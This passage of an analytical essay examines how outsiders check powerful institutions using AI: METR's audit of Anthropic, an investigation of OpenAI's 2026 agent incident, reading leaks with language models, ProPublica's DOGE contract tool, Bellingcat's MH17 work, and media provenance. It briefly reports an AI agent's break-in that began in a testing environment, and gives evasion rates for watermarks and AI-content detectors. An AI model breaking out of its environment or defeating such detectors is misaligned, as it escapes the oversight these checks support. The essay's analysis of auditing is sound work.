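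METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Fitting curves to benchmark scores takes hardly any compute, and more compute wouldn't have narrowed the range of estimates, because it depends on which assumptions one finds plausible.

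Access did reveal information the public couldn't have found. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report saying that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

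The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had secured the right to report that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

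A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

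Anthropic had begun to widen METR's access in mid-October, while the assessment was still under way. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

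Outsiders can also examine a company without its invitation. In October 2026 the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for giving METR access but backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the remaining information.

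### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's 2026 agent incident had much narrower terms. Goyal and colleagues report that it was limited to three people, six days at OpenAI's offices, and seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the result. If the evidence raised a new question during the investigation, it was presumably out of scope unless it fitted one of the seven.

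California's law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53, didn't apply to the break-in. Goyal and colleagues explain that developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in began in a testing environment and injured nobody.

METR has set out what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data with an AI classifier to learn how often similar incidents happened during training. METR adds that ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the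 behaviour changes, would help. It concedes that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

The last two items on that list could take a lot of computing power. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as having it read the same text. Searching all the training text with a model as large as the original would therefore take a third as much compute as the training did. An investigator who only wants to know how often something happened can have the model read a random sample instead, unless it was very rare.

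An ablation test takes nearly as much compute as the original training run if the investigator has to repeat the whole run without the suspect data, so C(A)/A is close to 1. Repeating only the last stage of training, or testing a smaller model, would take less compute but might miss the cause. Compute parity could matter here, but the investigator would first need the training data, which only the company can supply.

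Past audits therefore can't prove that compute never limits an auditor. None of the auditors above seems to have run out of compute, but those who couldn't get the training data never reached the stage where they might have.

### Whether a determined aggressor would simply refuse

A sceptic could say that these audits worked only on organisations that were careless or willing. Rotterdam answered a records request and accidentally disclosed its training data, and Anthropic invited its auditors in. Someone who planned to seize a state would do neither. There is also a selection effect, because most of the audits people know about are ones where the auditors gained access.

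The objection is largely right about audits that depend on consent, but it assumes that the target holds all the evidence, which is often false. X couldn't veto the feed experiment, because thousands of ordinary users could see their own feeds. Sweden's social insurance agency refused for years to tell Lighthouse Reports how its fraud-detection model worked. In 2024 Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis anyway. Using data from a separate government inspectorate, they found that the model disproportionately flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds. These methods work when a system deals with the public or when a second institution keeps records, but they don't help with a drone fleet that behaves normally until the day of a coup.

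The other reply is that refusal is itself evidence. How much it proves depends on how often innocent parties refuse. Suppose one agency in ten is hiding abuse, and that nine in ten of those refuse an audit. If 60% of the innocent agencies refuse as well, a refusal raises the probability of abuse from 10% to only 14%:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If only 5% of innocent organisations refuse, the probability that an organisation that refuses is guilty rises to 67%. A disclosure law that most organisations obey therefore makes refusal much stronger evidence of guilt, even before anyone enforces the law.

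AI companies currently have respectable reasons to refuse disclosure. Anthropic's refusal to give Parliament the full METR report is weak evidence of anything worse than commercial caution, since any company with valuable trade secrets might have refused too, and Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Byrne's second letter asks for a confidential copy. That wouldn't give competitors the secrets unless it leaked, so a second refusal would be harder to explain innocently.

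Facebook's case shows how a plausible excuse weakens the inference. The company could cite its users' privacy, and the public could not easily judge this claim until the FTC contradicted it. An aggressor in government can use an even better excuse, national security, which honest armies also invoke.

Refusing an audit also reveals little about what someone is hiding. The refusal may justify a search, a fine, or a decision not to buy the system, but a court can't learn from it which minister gave which order. And while an army can refuse to buy an unaudited model, citizens have to live under the ministry that uses it.

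An aggressor could also undermine an audit without refusing it. It could show auditors a copy of the system with the harmful parts removed, limit them to a few harmless questions, or let them see everything and then redact the important findings from their report. If the auditors have no right to disclose the redactions, the public sees a completed audit and no refusal that might raise suspicion. An aggressor that already controls the regulator and the press can refuse openly, because the people who would have acted on the refusal no longer have the power to do so.

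## Investigative reporting and the reading of large leaks

A reporter can sometimes get around a refusal, because the target is rarely the only one with evidence. An official may copy files, or a passer-by may film a convoy. To turn this evidence into a public finding, reporters have to obtain it, search it, corroborate it with sources the target doesn't control, and publish it in a form others can test.

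Most of the compute goes into searching. Computers turn scanned pages into text, index the text and, more recently, analyze its meaning. Compute also helps reporters corroborate findings when there is a register or photo archive to compare against, but it does little to help them persuade a frightened witness to talk.

### What it costs to read 11.5 million files

The Panama Papers were the internal files of Mossack Fonseca, a law firm that set up offshore companies. Press Gazette's *Panama Papers* reports that the files came from an anonymous source who never met the journalists and contacted them only through encrypted messages. About 400 journalists from 109 news organisations spent a year on the files. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) coordinated the work, and its *Wrangling 2.6TB of data* counts 11.5 million files.

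Extracting the text took a lot of computing even then. Three million of the files were images, and a member of the ICIJ team told Fathom, a design studio, that they ran 30 to 40 temporary servers in parallel on a job that could otherwise have taken months. People still had to read the files. ICIJ (2018) asks readers to imagine one journalist spending a minute on each file. At that rate, reading all 11.5 million would take about 192,000 hours, or 96 working years.

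A language model can now do a first reading. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per file, the leak contains 11.5 billion tokens, so one reading costs 11,500 times the price per million tokens. Suppose reading a million tokens costs $0.30 with a cheap open-weight model and $10 with a leading closed model, and writing costs five times as much per token with either. These are illustrative round figures, not any company's actual prices. The cheap model reads every file and writes a short note on each, and the leading model then rereads the 1% of files that look most promising.

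| Step | Tokens | Assumed price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model reads every file | 11.5 billion | $0.30 | $3,450 |
| Cheap model writes 50 tokens on each | 575 million | $1.50 | $860 |
| Leading model rereads the flagged 1% | 115 million | $10 | $1,150 |
| Leading model writes 500 tokens on each of these | 57.5 million | $50 | $2,880 |

The total is about $8,300. If the leading model did the first reading too, that reading alone would cost $115,000.

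The low price is plausible even for a large open model. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, so reading the leak would take 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. Eight chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in three and a half days. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, this would cost about $3,300.

The original project cost far more in staff time. If each of the 400 journalists spent only a tenth of a year on it, on a $60,000 salary, their pay came to $2.4 million, nearly 300 times the cost of the two-stage reading. But that money also paid for interviews, legal checks and finished articles, which the models don't supply.

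Reporters still have to read files after the models have filtered them. Suppose 1,000 of the files matter, and each model flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The first model flags about 116,000 files, of which 950 matter. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, it narrows these to about 2,050, of which about 900 matter. A reporter spending ten minutes on each would need almost nine weeks to read them. The two models together would also have missed about 100 of the important files.

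Reading a whole leak is a race task, since a ministry that runs on AI agents may produce a hundred times as many records. Finding one damning file is closer to a threshold task. If one file in 11,500 matters, as in this example, a random sample of 34,500 files has a 95% chance of including at least one, however large the leak is. The cheap model can read that many for about $10. The sample has to grow only if the aggressor's extra records make damning files a smaller share of the leak.

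Who runs the model also matters. A newsroom that sends its 115,000 most sensitive files to a leading AI company has to trust that company, which would be unwise if the company is the subject of the story. The newsroom could instead run an open-weight model on rented chips, which would keep the leak private except for whatever the chips' owner can see.

### The code behind a list of contracts

In 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated how the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) chose which contracts to cancel. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, had sent the VA a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia. On his second day, Lavingia finished a tool that used a language model to flag contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without them. It flagged more than 2,000. The case tests whether outsiders can find out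 how AI shaped an official decision, although it involved cost-cutting by an elected government rather than a coup.

According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the story began when an insider approached the reporter Vernal Coleman with internal documents. The reporters later obtained a larger set on an SD card, including the tool's code and some of its results. Lavingia had already put a version of the code online in March, with Musk's approval. The leak added the link between the code and particular contracts.

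The reporters could then read the instructions and find the errors in them. ProPublica explained in a companion article that the tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. In one case it failed to extract any details and still recommended cancelling the contract, which paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

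The reporters looked up the flagged contracts on public contracting websites to find out what had happened to them, and talked to people who knew what the contracts did. They also showed the code to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, all of whom called it flawed. Lavingia would only talk off the record at first, but agreed to an interview after DOGE fired him in May. He said he was fired for speaking to another magazine.

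ProPublica published in June, less than three months after Lavingia wrote the tool. It could confirm the cancellation of only about two dozen flagged contracts, although the VA said it had ended nearly 600 overall. The VA said its staff reviewed every decision several times, and Lavingia said no contract ended without human review. The reporting therefore showed that the tool was bad, but not how often it determined whether a contract was canceled. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. According to ProPublica, they complained that the department had given them no briefings and no complete and accurate list of cancellations.

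Checking the tool took more effort than building it. Reading the first 10,000 characters of all 76,000 VA contracts twice would have used about 500 million tokens, or $150 at the cheap price above. ProPublica needed several reporters, outside experts and weeks of calls. The reporters didn't need more compute than DOGE, but their investigation surely took more money and work than $150 and one engineer's first week on the job.

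The tool is also a warning to newsrooms, because it used a language model to read a large set of documents in a hurry, as a reporter with a leak would want to do. Its mistakes suggest that a newsroom should give the model whole documents, let it answer that it can't tell, and compare the figures it extracts with a public database where one exists. The newsroom should also check both for documents the model wrongly flagged and for ones it missed. ProPublica found that Lavingia's prompt corrected the model only for flagging too few contracts, and a reporter hoping for a scoop could easily make the same mistake.

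### A missile launcher with a missing digit

Some investigations start without an insider. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Within hours, people were sharing pictures showing a Buk, a Russian-made mobile missile launcher, in nearby towns held by pro-Russian separatists. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, traced where the launcher had come from in *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014).

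The investigators used roads and buildings to work out where each picture was taken, and shadows to estimate when. They estimated that a photograph from the town of Snizhne was taken at about 1:30 p.m. Associated Press reporters had separately seen a Buk there about three hours before the crash. A later video showed the launcher in Luhansk with at least one missile missing.

Bellingcat then found 16 videos of a Russian military convoy that had driven from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border in June. Eight showed a Buk whose number began with 3 and ended with 2, with the middle digit worn away. Its painted markings and the damage along its side matched the launcher in Ukraine.

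Bellingcat did not identify the missing digit until *The lost digit* (2016), which worked out that the middle digit in the brigade's numbering system stands for one of three batteries, so the launcher had to be Buk 312, 322 or 332. Comparing damage along the side had worked in 2014 but matched none of the three, because the photographs were old and Buk 332 had probably been repaired since. The investigators compared other features instead. Buk 312 had only hollow wheels and Buk 322 only spoked ones. Buk 332 and the launcher in the convoy both had spoked wheels except for a hollow one in second place on the right, and both had the same dent in the left side panel.

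All of this took patience, an internet connection and almost no computing power. Russia's armed forces had far more resources, but these didn't help once soldiers and bystanders had posted their pictures. RFE/RL reported that in May 2018 the official Dutch-led investigation also tied the launcher to the brigade from Kursk, using similar "fingerprints". The investigation was withholding further evidence to avoid alerting suspects. Bellingcat had published its first report three and a half years earlier, though it had neither the power nor the duty to prepare a prosecution.

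### What outsiders can't settle about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The US military was using software called the Maven Smart System to help pick targets, and reporters have since tried to establish what part it played in the strike.

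Investigators learned much about the strike itself. PolitiFact describes how Bellingcat matched trees, walls and power poles in an Iranian video to satellite images. The video showed a Tomahawk missile, and of the countries fighting, only the United States had Tomahawks. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months searching public sources and identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission later gave the same figures and attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles.

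The cause is much less clear. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed targets never received this information. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked at whether AI models were to blame.

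These facts fit at least two explanations. The database may have contained an error that would have led to the same strike without any AI. Or the software may have cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, removing the time in which somebody would have noticed a school. Both explanations are compatible with the account of Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, who told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

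To choose between them, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed about the site, who approved the target, how long they looked at it and what warnings they had. The Pentagon holds those records. The investigators' findings reached US Central Command in April, according to the broadcaster KEYT, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. In June 2026, President Trump said of Minab, "I don't think it was us." By contrast, the Defense Department accepted responsibility within a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

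More compute could improve the satellite comparison or find another video, but it can't reconstruct what only a few officers saw on a screen. So outsiders could establish what hit the school without official help, but almost everything known about AI's role comes from people who spoke anonymously about a review they weren't supposed to discuss.

### Fewer people who can leak

An aggressor who replaces officials with AI has fewer such people to worry about. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one leak is

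1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 99% for 500 people and under 10% for ten. The real figure for a small group is probably lower, because the aggressor would choose its members for their loyalty. A checker can't make up for this with compute, since there would be no files to read.

The VA case gives some support to this worry. One engineer did work that would otherwise have needed many contract specialists, and Lavingia said it would have been impossible to review 90,000 contracts by hand within the 30-day deadline. But there were still plenty of witnesses, including the VA employees who handled the tool's list, the contractors who lost work, and one insider who had the code.

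AI also leaves better evidence for a leaker to hand over. A committee that cancels a contract may never write down its real reasons, but Lavingia's instructions to the model were in writing, including the ones that pushed it to flag more. A single leaker can now expose the exact orders behind thousands of decisions. That helps only if the system keeps its instructions and someone outside the plot can get to them. A fully loyal AI workforce run by a handful of people might meet neither condition.

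### Forged leaks

An aggressor could also flood reporters with fake documents. At the prices above, writing 2,000 false memos of 1,000 tokens each costs $3, and a reporter who spends ten minutes on each loses 333 hours. A model can cheaply discard the clumsy fakes, but people still have to check the convincing ones.

These cases have involved false claims from the start, but so far they have been a few lies from official sources rather than large numbers of forged files. Russia's defence ministry said that the video of the Buk in Luhansk was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control, and cited a billboard in the background. Bellingcat located the scene in Luhansk, where a resident had photographed the same billboard. In the Minab case, Iran's government controlled much of the information and used the dead children for propaganda, and the number of dead remained uncertain for months. Fabricated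 images are also already in circulation. EconoTimes illustrated its article on Minab with a picture of the ruined school that it had generated with AI and labelled as such.

A forger has to make a fake agree with every record that other people hold. One video of a missile launcher is easy to invent, but the convoy appeared in 16 videos from different places, in soldiers' own photographs and in a local news report. Comparing records exposes forgeries of events that many people saw much better than it exposes a forged secret memo, because there may be nothing to compare the memo with except the file's own history.

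A flood of fakes merely slows down a newsroom that confirms what it publishes, so a more cunning aggressor might slip a few false files into a genuine leak and reveal them after publication to make readers distrust the rest. Reading the leak with a better model wouldn't reliably catch these files. Checking each claim against an outside source before publication would, but the newsroom would have to leave out true claims that no outside source could confirm.

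### Finding the source

AI that reads documents cheaply helps newsrooms, but it also helps anyone trying to find their sources. If 10,000 officials each write 5,000 tokens a day, the open model can read all of it for $15 a day at the assumed price. It would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of the officials, it flags about 100 innocent people for every real leaker. An ordinary employer couldn't dismiss them all, but an aggressor may be willing to.

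Punishment can also deter sources without sophisticated detection. VA employees asked ProPublica to withhold their names because they feared for their jobs. In Iran, the government shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and people around Minab reportedly faced detention for trying to contact foreign media. Most people who spoke to the Associated Press about the school asked for anonymity. These accounts are evidence that fear silences sources, but none mentions AI surveillance, so they don't show that AI has made sources easier to find.

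Sources can protect themselves to some extent. The Panama Papers source stayed anonymous even to the journalists, and files on an SD card need not pass through a monitored network. But encryption hides only a message's contents. An employer who records which account opened which file can still compare those records with what a newspaper prints, and if only three people opened a memo, the employer hardly needs AI to narrow down the suspects. Newsrooms can make this harder by withholding details or waiting until more people have seen the file, but doing so weakens or delays the story.

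## Proving where a recording or document came from

When reporters have nothing to compare a leaked memo with, they depend on the file's history. They may want to confirm that the file is authentic, meaning it came from a particular source and nobody has altered it since. Or they may want to check whether it is fake, usually without help from whoever made it. People often confuse these tasks, but a genuine file may have no proof of origin, and a fake detector can miss a forgery.

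### How a signature works

A digital signature starts from a hash, the kind of short code that can reveal tampering with a model. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel in a photo produces a completely different number.

Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't identify the sender. For that, the signer creates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which everyone may have. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes, together with an exponent e. The private key is another exponent, d, which is easy to calculate for anyone who knows the primes. If h is the file's hash, the signer computes the signature s and the checker tests it:

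s = hᵈ mod N

sᵉ mod N = h

Here "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Take N = 33 (3 × 11), e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the hash is 5. The signer computes 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33, so the signature is 14. A checker who knows only 33 and 3 computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches. If somebody has altered the photo, its hash is no longer 5 and the check fails. (Real systems use a far larger N and pad the hash first.)

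To sign a different photo, a forger needs d, and the known way to get it is to factor N. Factoring 33 is easy, but real keys usually have 2,048 bits or more. RSA-896, which Weis factored with Claude in September 2026, has only 896. With the usual exponent of 65,537, the checker needs 17 multiplications of 2,048-bit numbers, which take well under a millisecond. Hashing a five-megabyte photo adds a few milliseconds, and neither step takes longer if the forger buys more chips.

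A forger could also look for two files with the same hash, get the signer to sign the harmless one, and then substitute the other. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Even if each of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents could try 10¹⁵ files a second, far more than it really could, the search would take around 670 million years.

### What a C2PA record proves

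The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The standard's basic unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A camera hashes the picture, puts the hash in the manifest and signs it. A program called a validator then tests the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted ones, and hashes the picture again to see whether the result matches the hash in the manifest.

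If everything matches, the signer made these statements and the protected parts of the file haven't changed. The statements may still be false. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard often fails to provide even this limited assurance. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid.

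The researchers could also replace the date on a signed image, and change the location on one from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, without validators detecting the changes. The same image file from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later. This is a serious problem for anyone documenting abuses that may not reach a court for years. The faults can be fixed because they lie in how the standard uses signatures, not in the mathematics of the signatures. The Pixel and a later version of the standard include some of the researchers' suggestions. For now, the researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

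Manifests are also easy to lose, because taking a screenshot, re-encoding a file or uploading it to most websites removes them. The camera may also never have made one, so a missing manifest doesn't show whether the file is genuine.

### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly alters an AI-generated image, video, sound or text in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) says the mark was designed to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. Google says more than 180 billion items carry it, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

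Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the detector covers the output of four companies, and that a scan that finds no watermark can't prove a person made the file. An aggressor can use an open-weight model that adds no watermark.

Watermarks in text are weaker. In a simple scheme, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as preferred before each word, and the model chooses those words more often. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 preferred ones, give or take seven, so 130 would be very unlikely by chance. Rewording the text destroys the pattern. OpenAI's watermark may work differently. Its detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when the target is to flag at most 1% of unmarked text. That figure falls to 17% once someone changes a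 quarter of the words, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

A watermark can also help recover a lost manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, proposes a watermark containing a reference number that leads to a stored copy. The report examines 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and "soft" hashes, which match files that look alike. Only 20 justified high confidence, in each case because of the signed hash.

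### Support in 2026

Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023. Young and colleagues list later models from Canon, Nikon and Google. Sony's version still covers photographs but not video, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution* page. In September 2026, Apple introduced a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the data from the camera sensor, but it works outside C2PA, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains. Most people who witness something important will presumably be carrying an older phone.

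Platforms label AI-generated content inconsistently even when the AI companies cooperate. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

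Commercial and legal pressure is growing. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, and in December Meta said it would limit the reach of realistic AI content without a label, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Young and colleagues describe a Californian law that will require large platforms to preserve and display provenance records where feasible from January 2027, and camera manufacturers to offer them from 2028.

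Provenance records can also endanger a source. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker anonymously passes on footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software asked for her name and email address when she installed it, so the provenance record might identify her.

### Detecting a fake without the maker's help

A detector is usually a model trained on genuine and fake files. It picks up traces that particular generators leave, so it tends to do worse when a new generator leaves different ones. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector that scored about 99% on two standard collections of fake faces and about 80% on fakes gathered from the internet.

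Detectors scored lower in other tests. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 fake images with up-to-date methods. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUROC above 0.6 (guessing gives 0.5). Ordinary JPEG compression could significantly worsen the results.

Even after further training, three open detectors got between 61% and 69% of cases right on a collection of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, while the best commercial product got 82%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, then raised one of the open methods to 81% just by choosing better training settings. A small team can therefore keep up with the commercial products, at least on fakes from a known period, but its detector may not work on next year's fakes.

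Young and colleagues think Microsoft's own detectors could reach about 95% on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite attacks that pushed some detectors' success below 30%. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on adversarial images cut one kind of attack's success rate from 41% to 2%, but a forger can switch to another kind. The forger can also test fakes against any public detector and release only the ones that pass.

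Text detectors have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025), GPTZero recognised 82% of paraphrased DeepSeek text, but only 52% when the paraphrasing tool was set to sound human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that GPTZero and another detector, Pangram, each missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been run through a commercial "humanizer". They also flagged 8.9% and 14.9%, respectively, of original research abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of those abstracts may have been written with AI, so some of the flags may have been correct.

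False alarms matter a lot when most files are genuine. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake, and its detector correctly classifies 82% of each kind. It flags 41 fakes and 171 genuine clips, so about four out of five flagged clips are genuine.

Detection looks like a race task because the checker has to keep adapting as generators change. But none of these tests measured how the compute a checker needs grows with the forger's, and the result from Castaneda and colleagues suggests that up-to-date examples and careful training may matter more than compute.

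### When a true recording is called a fake

When everyone knows that recordings are easy to fake, guilty people can dismiss a genuine one as AI. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. People were dismissing real footage as fake before generative AI existed. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy filming about fifteen years ago, partly because so many people were claiming that real footage from places like Syria was false.

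Labels meant to expose fakes can make this worse. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photo so that it gets an accurate AI label. Viewers who see only the label may dismiss the whole picture. Showing them the original and the edited area would help.

A detector can't settle such a dispute, because it gives only a probability and the accused can point to its error rate. A signature made at the moment of filming is a much better answer, and Young and colleagues consider it the only trustworthy one, but no amount of compute can add it afterwards. If signed recordings become normal, people may start to distrust unsigned ones, including those from witnesses who couldn't afford a new phone.

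### False contexts and captured keys

A genuine video of last year's army exercise can pass as footage of a coup today. Software that detects fakes would correctly find nothing wrong, and the video's signature would be valid. A signed date and place should expose the false caption, but Golaszewski and colleagues managed to change those details. Someone can also point a signing camera at a screen. Sony checks whether the subject has depth to prevent this, but no camera can detect whether people staged the scene. Reporters still need independent evidence of what happened.

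An aggressor may also control the device or the signing key. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that someone who controls an Android phone can make it sign forged images as genuine captures, even when the camera app has C2PA's highest security rating. A ministry that holds its own signing key can sign whatever it likes without breaking into anything, and the signature will correctly show that the ministry signed it.

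Digital signatures can also work against the ministry. Many mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages. If a reporter receives a leaked email with its signature intact, and someone has kept the public key, the reporter can show that the email passed through the ministry's server. To deny this, the ministry would have to claim that a thief had used its private key. A careful aggressor would turn signing off, or publish its old private keys so that anyone could have forged the message.

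### If the mathematics fails

Signatures are only as secure as the mathematics behind them. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call to switch to these standards as soon as possible.

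A photo signed today will keep some value, but its signature may not stay reliable. If the signing method is broken, a court in 2032 won't be able to tell a signature from 2026 from one forged the week before and backdated. Documenters can guard against this by re-signing the file's hash now with one of the newer standards and leaving dated copies of the hash with several institutions the aggressor doesn't control. This costs almost nothing, but they have to do it before anyone can forge the old signatures.

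Confirming a signed file is therefore a threshold task as long as the signature method is secure, while detecting fakes remains a race. Finding out whether the method is still secure may also be a race. The two companies reported what their unreleased models had found, but an aggressor with exclusive access to such a model could keep its findings secret. If the flaw it found allowed forgery, every validator would still accept the forged files, and checkers would need a model good enough to find the same flaw.

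## Challenging automated power in court

A reporter who wants to know why a ministry's software flagged someone has to investigate. Someone who sues the ministry can sometimes make it explain, and may win if it can't. A lawsuit can therefore shift much of the work of checking onto the party being checked.

### How a lawsuit moves the work

A claimant first needs standing, which in American federal courts means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Proving standing takes no compute, but it can be hard when the system is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the claimants couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their messages.

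In a European privacy case, the claimant only has to show that the state interfered with their private life. The state then has the burden of justifying the interference as lawful and necessary. If neither side can prove a disputed point, the side with the burden loses on it. This matters a great deal for software, because proving a claim such as "this system has no hidden instruction" may take more resources than anyone has.

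Courts can also compel disclosure. An American agency defending a decision normally has to file the administrative record, the papers on which it based that decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to platform data without a lawsuit, but courts can also order ministries to disclose information.

A judge can issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. If waiting for the final ruling would cause lasting harm, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction first. To order a ministry to switch off a system, the judge doesn't have to rebuild that system or run a better one.

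### SyRI

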